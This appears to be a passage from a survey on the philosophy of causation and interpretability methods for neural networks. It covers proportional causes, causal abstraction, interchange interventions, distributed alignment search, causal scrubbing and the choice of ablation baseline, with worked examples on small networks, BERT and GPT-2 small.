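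Kim's argument uses supervenience. One property supervenes on others if it cannot differ without some difference in them. Under his exclusion principle, if a property F is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on F can cause that effect. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and does so. The intention supervenes on a particular pattern of firing neurons, and that pattern was sufficient for the movement, so by the principle the intention did not cause the monkey to reach.

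For an artificial network, the principle would mean that a "plural" state never causes it to produce "are", because the exact activations cause that output. But activations are themselves determined by voltages in a computer chip, so the same reasoning would deny that activations cause anything.

Stephen Yablo replied in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning neither too specific nor too general. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets, who pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo held that the target's being red caused the peck and that its being scarlet did not, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

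Yablo thought that a mental property is related to its physical basis as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that the relation is different, in part because shades of the same color exclude each other. The analogy is also imperfect for activations, because a single vector at the word "keys" can encode number, grammatical category and meaning at once, whereas scarlet is a shade of only one color.

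List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, keep Yablo's conclusion without relying on this analogy. In their account, F makes a difference to G if both of these hold across relevantly similar situations:

- whenever F is present, G is present;
- whenever F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose any dose of a drug from 150 mg upwards cures an illness, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "A dose above 50 mg" is too general to be the difference-maker, because 100 mg would not have worked. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would have worked too. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions, since the patient would recover if they took such a dose and would not recover if they didn't. In Lewis's theory, the first condition is automatically true once the cause and the effect have both occurred. List and Menzies reject this, because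 the condition could then never rule out a cause for being too general.

By this standard, the monkey's intention is the difference-maker, and the exact firing pattern is too specific, if a slightly different pattern would still have realized the same intention and produced the same movement. In the equality network, when the second pair matches, the output is "different" in every reachable state where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are unequal, and "same" in the state where they are equal. The exact state (1, 0) fails the second condition because (0, 1) would also have given "different". The proportional cause is therefore that the neurons are unequal. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's work, describes such details as irrelevant once the higher-level fact is given.

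On List and Menzies's account, a higher-level property, a lower-level one, or both can make the difference to an effect. If a pigeon pecks only at crimson, crimson rather than red makes the difference. Both levels make a difference when the effect would disappear if the higher-level property were realized even slightly differently. Which case applies is an empirical question about each system. For a language model, a researcher could replace the model's plural state from one sentence with its plural states from others and see whether the verb stays "are". If the verb often changed, "plural" would be too coarse a description of the cause.

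### Objections to proportionality

Kim answered that he meant causation as production, a stronger relation than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies respond that nobody has explained production clearly. If it means that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to become pregnant. Their reply does not rule out a better account of production. But an ablation measures whether the output depends on a component, so difference-making is the relevant notion for interpreting it.

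A more serious problem is that the result depends on which alternatives count as relevantly similar. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, points out that Woodward's definition of proportionality allows us to compare a scarlet target with a cyan one. Sophie pecks at the first and not the second, so each color corresponds to one outcome. Similarly, if a researcher considers only the states (1, 0) and (0, 0) in the equality network, the exact state appears just as proportional as the abstract one.

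Franklin-Hall argues that requiring the cause to cover every way the effect might come about would make the cause too broad. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. Under this requirement, the best explanation of the peck would be that the target was red or one of these other things happened, which is not how anyone explains behavior.

*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports Woodward's reply that the ordinary principles for choosing variables already forbid such combinations. Scientists use separate variables for causes that work along distinct pathways and that they can manipulate independently, such as the color of the target and the tickling. This seems right for networks too. A researcher should not merge a plural state and a general bias towards "are" into one variable just because either can produce "are". But the principle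 requires a way to tell pathways apart, and in a densely connected network that may be as hard as the original problem. Woodward later made only the weaker claim that proportionality permits coarse variables but does not require them.

The survey also describes a problem called piggybacking. A coin's size and shape determine the sound it makes when it hits the floor. Its value can be mistaken for a cause of the sound, because a coin of a different value would usually have had a different size and so made a different sound. Researchers can make the same mistake when they label a network's states. If every plural subject in a test set ends in "s", the labels "plural" and "ends in s" will pass the same tests. Adding "men" and "children" to the test set would distinguish the two labels.

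The choice of variables can even determine whether a state has any effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the equality task, in which a variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No other part of the circuit uses D₁, so overwriting it never affects the answer.

But we can define a new variable, B₂, that equals 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree and 0 otherwise. In a normal run, B₂ shows whether the second pair matches, and the output equals 1 exactly when D₁ and B₂ agree. Described in terms of D₁ and B₂, the circuit follows the simple algorithm. D₁ now makes a difference, because changing it while holding B₂ fixed also changes D₂, which the output copies.

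Both descriptions are mathematically accurate, so a researcher can conclude that D₁ is idle only if there are limits on which new variables may be defined. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a system implements a computation only relative to a permitted class of redescriptions. The class might allow rotations of a layer's vector but not arbitrary combinations of its values.

### Stability and specificity

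*Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) discusses two other ways causal relationships differ. One is stability, or whether a relationship still holds when background conditions change. The link between *h*₁ and the answer is unstable because it disappears when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are swapped. The link between the answer and whether *h*₁ equals *h*₂ holds on all 16 inputs. The effects of a network's parts may be just as unstable as that of *h*₁, and a researcher who tests only one kind of sentence would miss this.

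A cause is highly specific if different values of it lead to correspondingly different effects, ideally one for one. Specificity is related to Lewis's idea of influence. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, connects it to the distinction biologists draw between instructive causes, which determine the details of an effect, and permissive causes, which only allow it to happen. For example, a protein may act as a switch that permits an entire body part to form without determining the part's details.

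An ablation can fail to distinguish a component that selects among outputs from one that merely allows them. Suppose that one component must be active before a language model will produce any verb, and another carries the subject's number. Removing either could stop the model from producing "are", but only changing the second component's value from plural to singular would turn "are" into "is". To find out which role a component has, a researcher has to try several values, including ones that should lead to a different answer.

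### Standing constraints

A representation of number may last for only one sentence, whereas a functional constraint is a lasting structure that rules out or discourages a class of outputs across many inputs. Removing the constraint changes the output only on inputs where the network would otherwise have produced one of those outputs. The average effect of removing it, measured over ordinary text, can therefore be tiny even if the constraint has a decisive effect on those inputs.

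To pick out a constraint, a researcher needs to specify which outputs it discourages, which inputs it operates on, and which part of the network is responsible. The test set then needs inputs on which the rest of the network would produce one of those outputs without the constraint.

Number states and constraints also require different interventions. A number state is the value of a variable, so a researcher can overwrite it during a run. A constraint is part of the mechanism that computes such values, and its weights are the same for every input. Testing it means replacing one function with another, as when an engineer swaps one kind of logic gate for another. If the constraint is spread across many weights, the researcher may first have to decompose them.

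In 1988 the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made a drop in temperature have that effect, such as an electrician wiring the thermostat to the furnace. In a language model, the prompt triggers a particular output, and training is the structuring cause of how the network responds to prompts. A constraint is a product of training, as the wiring is a product of the electrician's work, so removing a constraint tests the effect of that constraint rather than the effect of training.

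The wiring can be a cause of the output, although some people would call it a background condition. Alicia Juarrero argued in *Dynamics in Action* (1999) that constraints are a distinctive kind of cause that changes how likely a system's possible behaviors are without pushing it into any of them. Woodward's criterion gives a simpler reason to count constraints as causes. If replacing the structure would change the output on some input, the structure is a cause of that output, however long it has been there.

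### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 small. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, copying it from the text. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes other continuations more likely, including the correct one, "war". If the earlier layers do not predict a repeated word, the head has nothing to suppress.

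The head's benefit is concentrated in a few cases, as one would expect of a constraint. The 5 percent of predictions it affected most accounted for half of its total contribution to the model's accuracy, measured by the probability the model gives to the actual next token. McDougall and colleagues sampled from these predictions and classified 80 percent of the sample as copy suppression. A prediction qualified if a token in the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

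They also examined the weights to find out how general the behavior is. For 84.7 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most. For 95.7 percent, predicting a token made the head attend to that token more than to any other. These calculations used simplified inputs, but in real text, the token that the head attended to strongly was among the ten it suppressed most in 78 percent of cases. By the standard of proportionality, "lowers the logit of 'love'" is too specific a description, because the head lowers the logit of almost any token that is already in the text and that the model is about to repeat.

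To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else that it does. At each position, they kept its response only to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. From that response, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit, and they replaced the rest with average values. They then compared the damage with that from replacing the head's entire direct contribution to the output:

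$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{whole contribution removed}}}.$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values. The result was 76.9 percent on average, and 88.1 percent for the 1 percent of predictions on which removing the head mattered most. This is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main function. However, almost a quarter of the average effect remains unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues could not say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

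L10H7 improves the model's predictions over ordinary text by suppressing unwarranted repetition, but in an earlier, narrower test it seemed to favor the wrong answer. That test used sentences of the form "After John and Mary arrived, Mary handed a drink to", which should end with "John". Three other heads copy "John" to the output, and L10H7 counteracts them. When researchers ablate the three copying heads, L10H7 and a similar head stop suppressing "John", which hides part of the damage. The two heads account for 39 percent of the network's compensation in this task.

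## Swapping internal states to test a proposed computation

Copy suppression is a hypothesis about what one attention head does, but researchers also propose whole algorithms with several intermediate steps. For example, the equality network might check each pair for a match and then compare the two results. Its 16 answers cannot confirm that it does, because other algorithms would give the same answers. A stronger test is to change an intermediate result in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether both give the same answer.

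### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction defines when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a detailed one. Here the detailed, low-level model is the network, which has 13 neurons, and the simple, high-level model is the algorithm, which has four inputs, A₁ to A₄. The variable B₁ equals 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise. B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The answer C equals 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

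To connect the two, a researcher divides the neurons into groups (a partition) and states how the values of each group translate into the value of a high-level variable (the alignment map). Geiger, Harding and Icard use this alignment for the equality network:

| Neurons | High-level variable | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ to *x*₄ | A₁ to A₄, one each | Same value |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ | B₁ | 1 if *h*₁ = *h*₂, otherwise 0 |
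| *h*₃ and *h*₄ | B₂ | 1 if *h*₃ = *h*₄, otherwise 0 |
| *k*₁ to *k*₄ | None | Left out |
| *y* | C | 1 ("same") if *y* = 0, otherwise 0 |

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if a researcher who intervenes on the network and then translates the result always ends up in the same place as one who translates the intervention first and then carries it out on the algorithm. In symbols, for a network *L*, an algorithm *H* and an intervention *i*,

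$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Solve gives the values of all the variables after the model has run. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates the intervention. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a translation. Setting *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 0.3 and 0.7 has no translation, because no input produces those values, and neither does overwriting *h*₁ alone, because *h*₁ is only part of a group.

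Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues proved that every alignment of this kind combines three operations: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Aligning the equality network requires all three, because the alignment leaves out the second hidden layer, merges *h*₁ and *h*₂ into one variable, and merges the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "unequal". Merging values corresponds to describing the pigeon's target as red rather than scarlet.

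Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, is a convenient way to test the equation. It runs the network on a base input but replaces the neurons' activations with those from a source input. The algorithm assigns a value to B₁ for the source input, and the patched activations should represent that value. If two source inputs put the neurons in the same state but give B₁ different values, the proposal has already failed.

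### Two swaps on the equality network

Both swaps below replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values on the source (1, 1, 0, 0). The source's first pair matches, so both values are 0.

| | Base (1, 0, 0, 0) | Base (1, 0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Network before the swap | *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *y* = 0.01: "different" | *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *y* = 0: "same" |
| Network after the swap | *a* = 0, *b* = 0, *y* = 0: "same" | *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *y* = 0.01: "different" |
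| Algorithm before the swap | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1: "different" | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0: "same" |
| Algorithm after the swap | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1: "same" | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0: "different" |

The network's output matches the algorithm's each time. The same replacement turns "different" into "same" on one base and "same" into "different" on the other. Neurons that only made the network more likely to output "same" could produce the first change but not the second.

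Some swaps should have no effect. Copying *h*₁ and *h*₂ from (0, 1, 0, 0) into a run on (1, 0, 0, 0) changes their values from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The alignment map assigns "unequal" to both states, and the answer remains "different". The network matches the algorithm on all 256 possible swaps of this pair of neurons (16 bases × 16 sources). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also checked every swap on their larger version of the network, which compares three shapes and so has 81 possible inputs, including all 531,441 cases in which the values for B₁ and B₂ came from two separate sources.

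### Interchange intervention accuracy

A trained network will rarely match an algorithm on every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps on which it does. For a set *D* of pairs, each with a base *b* and a source *s*,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[L_{\text{swap}(s)}(b) = H_{\text{swap}(s)}(b)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not.

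IIA is one way to measure approximate abstraction, in which the equation holds only to some degree. Any such measure requires choosing how to compare the two results, how often to test each intervention, and how to summarize the comparisons. IIA scores each comparison as right or wrong and takes the average. Other researchers have used the largest discrepancy instead, which is much stricter. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA compares only the final answers and ignores the algorithm's other variables and mechanisms.

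A high score can be less impressive than it looks, because on many pairs the algorithm predicts that the swap will change nothing. A component with no effect at all would pass those tests. On the equality network, the scores for B₁ are:

| Neurons swapped | IIA on all 256 pairs | IIA on the 128 pairs where the answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 100% | 100% |
| *h*₁ alone | 69% | 50% |
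| A neuron with no effect | 50% | 0% |

The right-hand column separates the three cases more clearly. Another remedy is to use a task where a successful swap gives an answer that neither input gives on its own. Suppose a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. On the base (1, 2, 3) it gives 6, and on the source (4, 5, 6) it gives 15. Swapping in the source's first sum should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, whereas the answer would still be 6 if the swap had no effect and 15 if the network simply gave the source's answer.

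### Natural language inference in BERT

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this kind of test to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program generated the sentences from templates and worked out the labels by comparing corresponding words, then phrases, then whole sentences. BERT labelled 88.5 percent of the test pairs correctly after training on the task, compared with 46.3 percent for an LSTM, an older type of network.

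The researchers wanted to know whether BERT had learned some of the program's steps. For each step they wrote a high-level model with a single intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases ("bread" and "bread" in the example above). They then searched dozens of positions in BERT for a vector that played the same role as that variable. At each position they took 1,000 examples that BERT had labelled correctly and swapped the vector between every ordered pair, a million swaps in all.

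They reported success rates for the swaps, but their main, stricter measure was the size of the largest set of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted label. At least one of those swaps had to change the label. They found a set of 383 examples for the object noun phrases, using a vector in BERT's fourth layer. The largest set for the LSTM had 7. BERT's sets for the program's other steps were smaller, with between 55 and 214 examples.

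These results are good evidence that BERT computes something like the relation between the object phrases, at least on some inputs. The comparison with the LSTM is less informative, since a network that fails at the task is unlikely to contain the steps for solving it. The evidence about exactly which words the vector summarizes is also weaker. The researchers tried adding words to the hypothesis or removing them. Every alternative gave a smaller set, but adding the subject noun of the first sentence reduced it only from 383 to 372.

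A probe could decode the relation between the object phrases from nearly every position the researchers examined, but swapping internal states had the predicted effect at only a few of them.

### Distributed alignment search

The 2021 study swapped whole vectors. If a vector carries several kinds of information, swapping all of it changes too much, and swapping individual neurons may not separate them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

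$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

The output is "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer from "false" to "true". But copying only *h*₁ from the source gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". This swap fails because each input has its own direction in the hidden layer, and neither direction lines up with a neuron. The intervention works if the researcher rotates both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate from the source to the base, and rotates the result forward again. The sum is then 1.88 and the answer is "true".

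In a trained network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it as follows:

1. Choose a high-level variable, a place in the network, and the number of dimensions *k* that the variable might occupy.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm with the variable swapped and record its answer. This is the counterfactual label.
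3. Run the network on each base, replacing a *k*-dimensional subspace of its activation with the value from the source.
4. Compare the network's output with the counterfactual label, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.
5. Repeat until the rotation stops improving, then measure IIA on pairs that the search has not seen.

If the columns of a matrix *R* are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap in step 3 is

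$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Multiplying by *RR*ᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, so the part of the vector outside the subspace keeps its base value. Boguraev and colleagues used this kind of swap, with *k* = 1, on subject–verb agreement. The new vector mixes two runs, so it may be one that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) investigates this problem.

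Researchers can choose *k* by repeating the search at several sizes, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of the search that learns the size along with the rotation, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. A later method, *PLOT* (2026), locates variables using optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another.

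Step 4 trains the rotation to make the hypothesis succeed. Held-out pairs can show whether the rotation has merely memorized its training pairs, but not whether the search had too much freedom. Restricting the search to rotations therefore matters, because almost any algorithm can be made to fit if the map is unrestricted. Even rotations can find structure that the network did not learn in training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. It could not improve on chance in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

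### What trained networks learned about equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also used DAS on a network trained on examples of the equality task. The network had three hidden layers, and each object was a random vector rather than a 0 or a 1. Its accuracy was perfect on objects that were not in its training data, which rules out simple memorization. The researchers used 640,000 pairs to learn each rotation.

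For the algorithm that computes both equality relations, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. Groups of individual neurons reached at most 0.60 in a brute-force search, and 0.73 when the researchers chose the neurons closest to the learned directions. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS scored 0.88 with one dimension for each relation, 0.97 with two, and 1.00 with eight, when the two subspaces together filled the whole layer. By the third layer, the score was at or near the chance level of 0.50, possibly because the network had already combined the two relations into an answer.

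The published scores are for the 640,000 training pairs, although the researchers also built a test set of 19,200 pairs. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the scores, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorize the answers to that many training pairs.

Even with a perfect score, the subspace might store the two objects themselves, with later layers working out whether they match. To check, the researchers learned a second rotation inside the subspace for the first relation and looked for the first object's identity. The test scored 0.51, no better than chance, so the subspace seems to hold the relation rather than the objects.

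The same check had a different result in BERT. The researchers trained it on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". The first entails the second because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "not playing instruments" entails "not playing sitars". A simple algorithm would work out the relation between the two words and reverse it if the sentence contains a negation.

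DAS found a perfect match for this algorithm in BERT's ninth layer, using 256 dimensions for the relation between the words and another 256 for negation. But the subspace for the relation could be split almost completely into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT apparently stored "taxi" and "car" rather than the fact that one entails the other. The original swaps had succeeded because copying both words from the source also copies whatever relation holds between them.

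### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

An IIA of 0.70 could mean that the algorithm is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied this problem in a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. DAS could find each number separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right, but no partial sum fitted perfectly.

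They solved this by letting different algorithms apply to different inputs. For each candidate algorithm, they drew a graph with every input as a node and scored each pair of inputs by whether both, one or neither of the swaps between them succeeded. They then built a set of inputs for each candidate, starting with those that had the most successful swaps and stopping before the average accuracy fell below a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest set to its candidate and repeated the procedure on the remaining inputs.

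Pîslar and colleagues assigned any inputs left at the end to a trivial model, which computes the answer in one step. This model is perfectly accurate because it makes no claim about how the network reaches its answer. They therefore reported both the IIA and the proportion of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm explains. A researcher can usually raise one by lowering the other.

They also tested the method on GPT-2 small as it evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". When they required perfect accuracy, single algorithms covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while two combinations covered 75 and 88 percent. When they required only 80 percent accuracy, single algorithms covered all the inputs. Combining algorithms can never reduce coverage, because the procedure starts with the inputs that the best single algorithm covers and adds to them. The procedure also uses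 the swap results to divide the inputs into groups, and that division is then used to explain the same results. The explanation would be more convincing if the inputs in each group shared a feature that a researcher could recognize in new inputs.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, added a test of this. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃", where each part was true half the time. A state in the seventh layer appeared to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then searched for a group of inputs in which swapping this state worked in both directions for at least 98 percent of pairs.

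In the identified group of inputs, "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was nearly always false, so the answer depended only on *o*₃. In most of the remaining inputs it was true, which makes the answer true regardless of *o*₃. Swaps usually succeeded within either group but often failed between the groups. A classifier could predict the group of a new input from the truth values of the three parts, so the division held beyond the original sample.

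The state probably carried *o*₃ rather than the answer. Such a state would have an expected IIA of 81 percent, close to the score Li and colleagues observed. The score made the hypothesis look decent even though it had named the wrong variable. When they added "*o*₁ and *o*₂" to the algorithm as a separate variable, DAS found an almost perfect match for it at a different position.

### Causal scrubbing

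The AI safety organization Redwood Research, in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), proposed a related test in which the answer should stay the same. If a hypothesis correctly describes which information matters at each step, a researcher can replace everything else without harming the network's performance. The hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of the proposed algorithm, and a statement of which parts correspond. It permits two kinds of replacement:

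- A part that represents some variable can take its value from any other input on which that variable is the same.
- A part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take its value from any input at all.

The method makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run. It starts at the output and works backwards, choosing new inputs at random for each part that feeds into the current one.

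Suppose the equality network is processing (1, 0, 0, 0), for which the answer is "different". The first pair does not match, so we can replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values from (0, 1, 1, 0), whose first pair does not match either. The second pair in the original input matches, so we can replace *h*₃ and *h*₄ with their values from (1, 1, 1, 1). The answer is still "different". If we had wrongly hypothesized that *h*₂ was irrelevant, we could have taken *h*₁ from (0, 1, 1, 0) and *h*₂ from (1, 1, 1, 1). Both would have been 0, and the answer would have changed to "same".

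Redwood Research measured the share of performance that survives the swaps, with 100 percent for the original network and 0 percent for one scored against shuffled labels. One experiment used a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of each parenthesis, while another head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When the hypothesis also described where the first two heads get their information, 88 percent of performance survived. When it described the other head's information instead, 84 percent survived, and when it described both, 72 percent survived. More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, which give errors more chances to show.

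The other experiment examined induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. The standard explanation involves a head that looks for the token after the previous "A". In a two-layer model, this hypothesis preserved only 35 percent of performance. The researchers raised the figure to 86 percent by revising the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens and receive information by additional routes. Part of that improvement may reflect a weaker claim, because the method no longer scrambles the additional routes.

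Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later called these negative results and said they were part of why the group stopped working on interpretability. He argued that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples, and that researchers had little incentive to use a test that made their explanations look bad. In the same discussion, another researcher replied that explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well under scrubbing.

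A hypothesis can pass the test and still be wrong. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overstate how much a hypothesis explains if the hypothesis leaves out a part of the network that normally works against the behavior, since scrambling that part may improve performance and offset damage elsewhere. A hypothesis that correctly describes the parts that affect the output can still pass with a false claim about a part that doesn't, because replacing that part's value never changes the output. An interchange intervention that should change the answer if the claim were true would expose the error, because the answer would stay the same.

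## Choosing what replaces the removed part

Causal scrubbing replaces each removed value with one from another input, but many researchers simply set a component to zero or to its average. As noted earlier, zero is still an input to the next layer, and it can be a misleading one. Take the model whose logit difference was 3*n* + 1, and suppose it stores the number state *n* in a neuron whose value is *h* = 6 + *n*, so that *h* is 7 after "keys" and 5 after "key". The logit difference is then

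$$3(h - 6) + 1.$$

Setting *h* to 0 gives a logit difference of −17, so the model outputs "is" with near certainty whatever the subject. For this neuron, zero is an extreme singular signal rather than the absence of a signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Mueller makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

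### The main methods

In the formulas below, *h*(*x*) is the component's value on the input *x*, and *X*′ is a random input from the same set. The function π turns a prompt into a counterfactual prompt, for example by changing "keys" to "key". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares most of these methods and introduces the last.

| Ablation | Replacement for *h*(*x*) | What "without it" means |
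|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The component outputs zero on every input |
| Mean | E[*h*(*X*′)] | The component outputs its average on every input |
| Resample | *h*(*X*′) | The component responds to some other input |
| Gaussian noise | *h*(*x*) + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²) | The component's signal is blurred |
| Counterfactual | *h*(π(*x*)) | The component responds to a prompt that differs in a chosen respect |
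| Counterfactual mean | E[*h*(π(*X*′))] | The component outputs its average over the counterfactual prompts |
| Optimal | The constant *a*\* that does the least damage | The rest of the model does as well as it can with no information from the component |

These methods give very different results even for the single neuron above. Suppose that half the test sentences have plural subjects and that "are" and "is" are the only possible tokens. The last column gives the loss gap, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the ablated predictions.

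| Ablation | Logit difference, plural subject | Logit difference, singular subject | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Zero (*h* = 0) | −17 | −17 | 9.1 |
| Mean (*h* = 6) | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Resample (*h* = 5 or 7 at random) | 4 or −2 | 4 or −2 | 1.29 |
| Counterfactual (number reversed) | −2 | 4 | 2.59 |
| Optimal (*h* ≈ 5.73) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.46 |

Mean ablation and resample ablation both produce an average logit difference of 1, but the model always chooses "are" after mean ablation and chooses "is" half the time after resample ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations.

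*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that both methods remove only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every test sentence had a plural subject, the mean of *h* would be 7 and mean ablation would change nothing. Keeping the information that the inputs share can help a researcher study one task while leaving the model's general handling of grammar intact. Because the choice of inputs determines what is removed, a researcher who reports a mean ablation has to say which inputs went into the mean.

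Counterfactual ablation gives more control over what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model stores the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows which components process the landmark. Neither patch would reveal a component that only represents that the sentence is about a location, because that is true of all three prompts.

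The drawback is that the two prompts need to match almost word for word. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so a patch at "city" would insert the model's state for "a". Matching pairs are also hard to construct for broad abilities such as mathematics.

Adding Gaussian noise to a representation doesn't require a second prompt. In the best-known use, from 2022, researchers added noise to the vectors that represented the name of a landmark or person at the start of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise, and that with slightly less, the model may still give the right answer.

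### An average that the network never produces

Some language models, as noted earlier, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose two neurons store the day as a point

$$(h_1, h_2) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta),$$

with seven evenly spaced angles θ. If each day is equally common, the mean is (0, 0), the center of the circle. The neurons never take this pair of values on any input, although each of them separately can take values near 0. Redwood Research objected to both zero and mean ablation on these grounds, and here the two coincide.

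How much harm this does depends on the later layers. If they score each day by how far the point lies in that day's direction, all seven days get the same score at the center. The model then guesses evenly, which is reasonable without information about the day. But training shaped the later layers only for points on the circle. A neuron that becomes active near the center might raise the logit of an unrelated word, and training would never have corrected it.

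Such accidents can also make an ablation seem to improve a model. In another of Redwood Research's examples, a model that predicts a number happens to give larger answers when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then seem to improve the model on data where its predictions are usually too low, and to harm it where they are usually too high.

When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, resampling always substitutes the point for a real day, never the center of the circle, which represents no day. If each day is equally likely to be drawn, the substitute is the wrong day six times out of seven, and the model will produce a confident output based on it.

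### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can damage performance. **Deletion** removes information about the input that later layers would have used. **Spoofing** adds false information. This information can make the model treat the input as a different one, as when resampling supplies the wrong day. It can also conflict with information from other components, which puts later layers in a state that did not occur in training.

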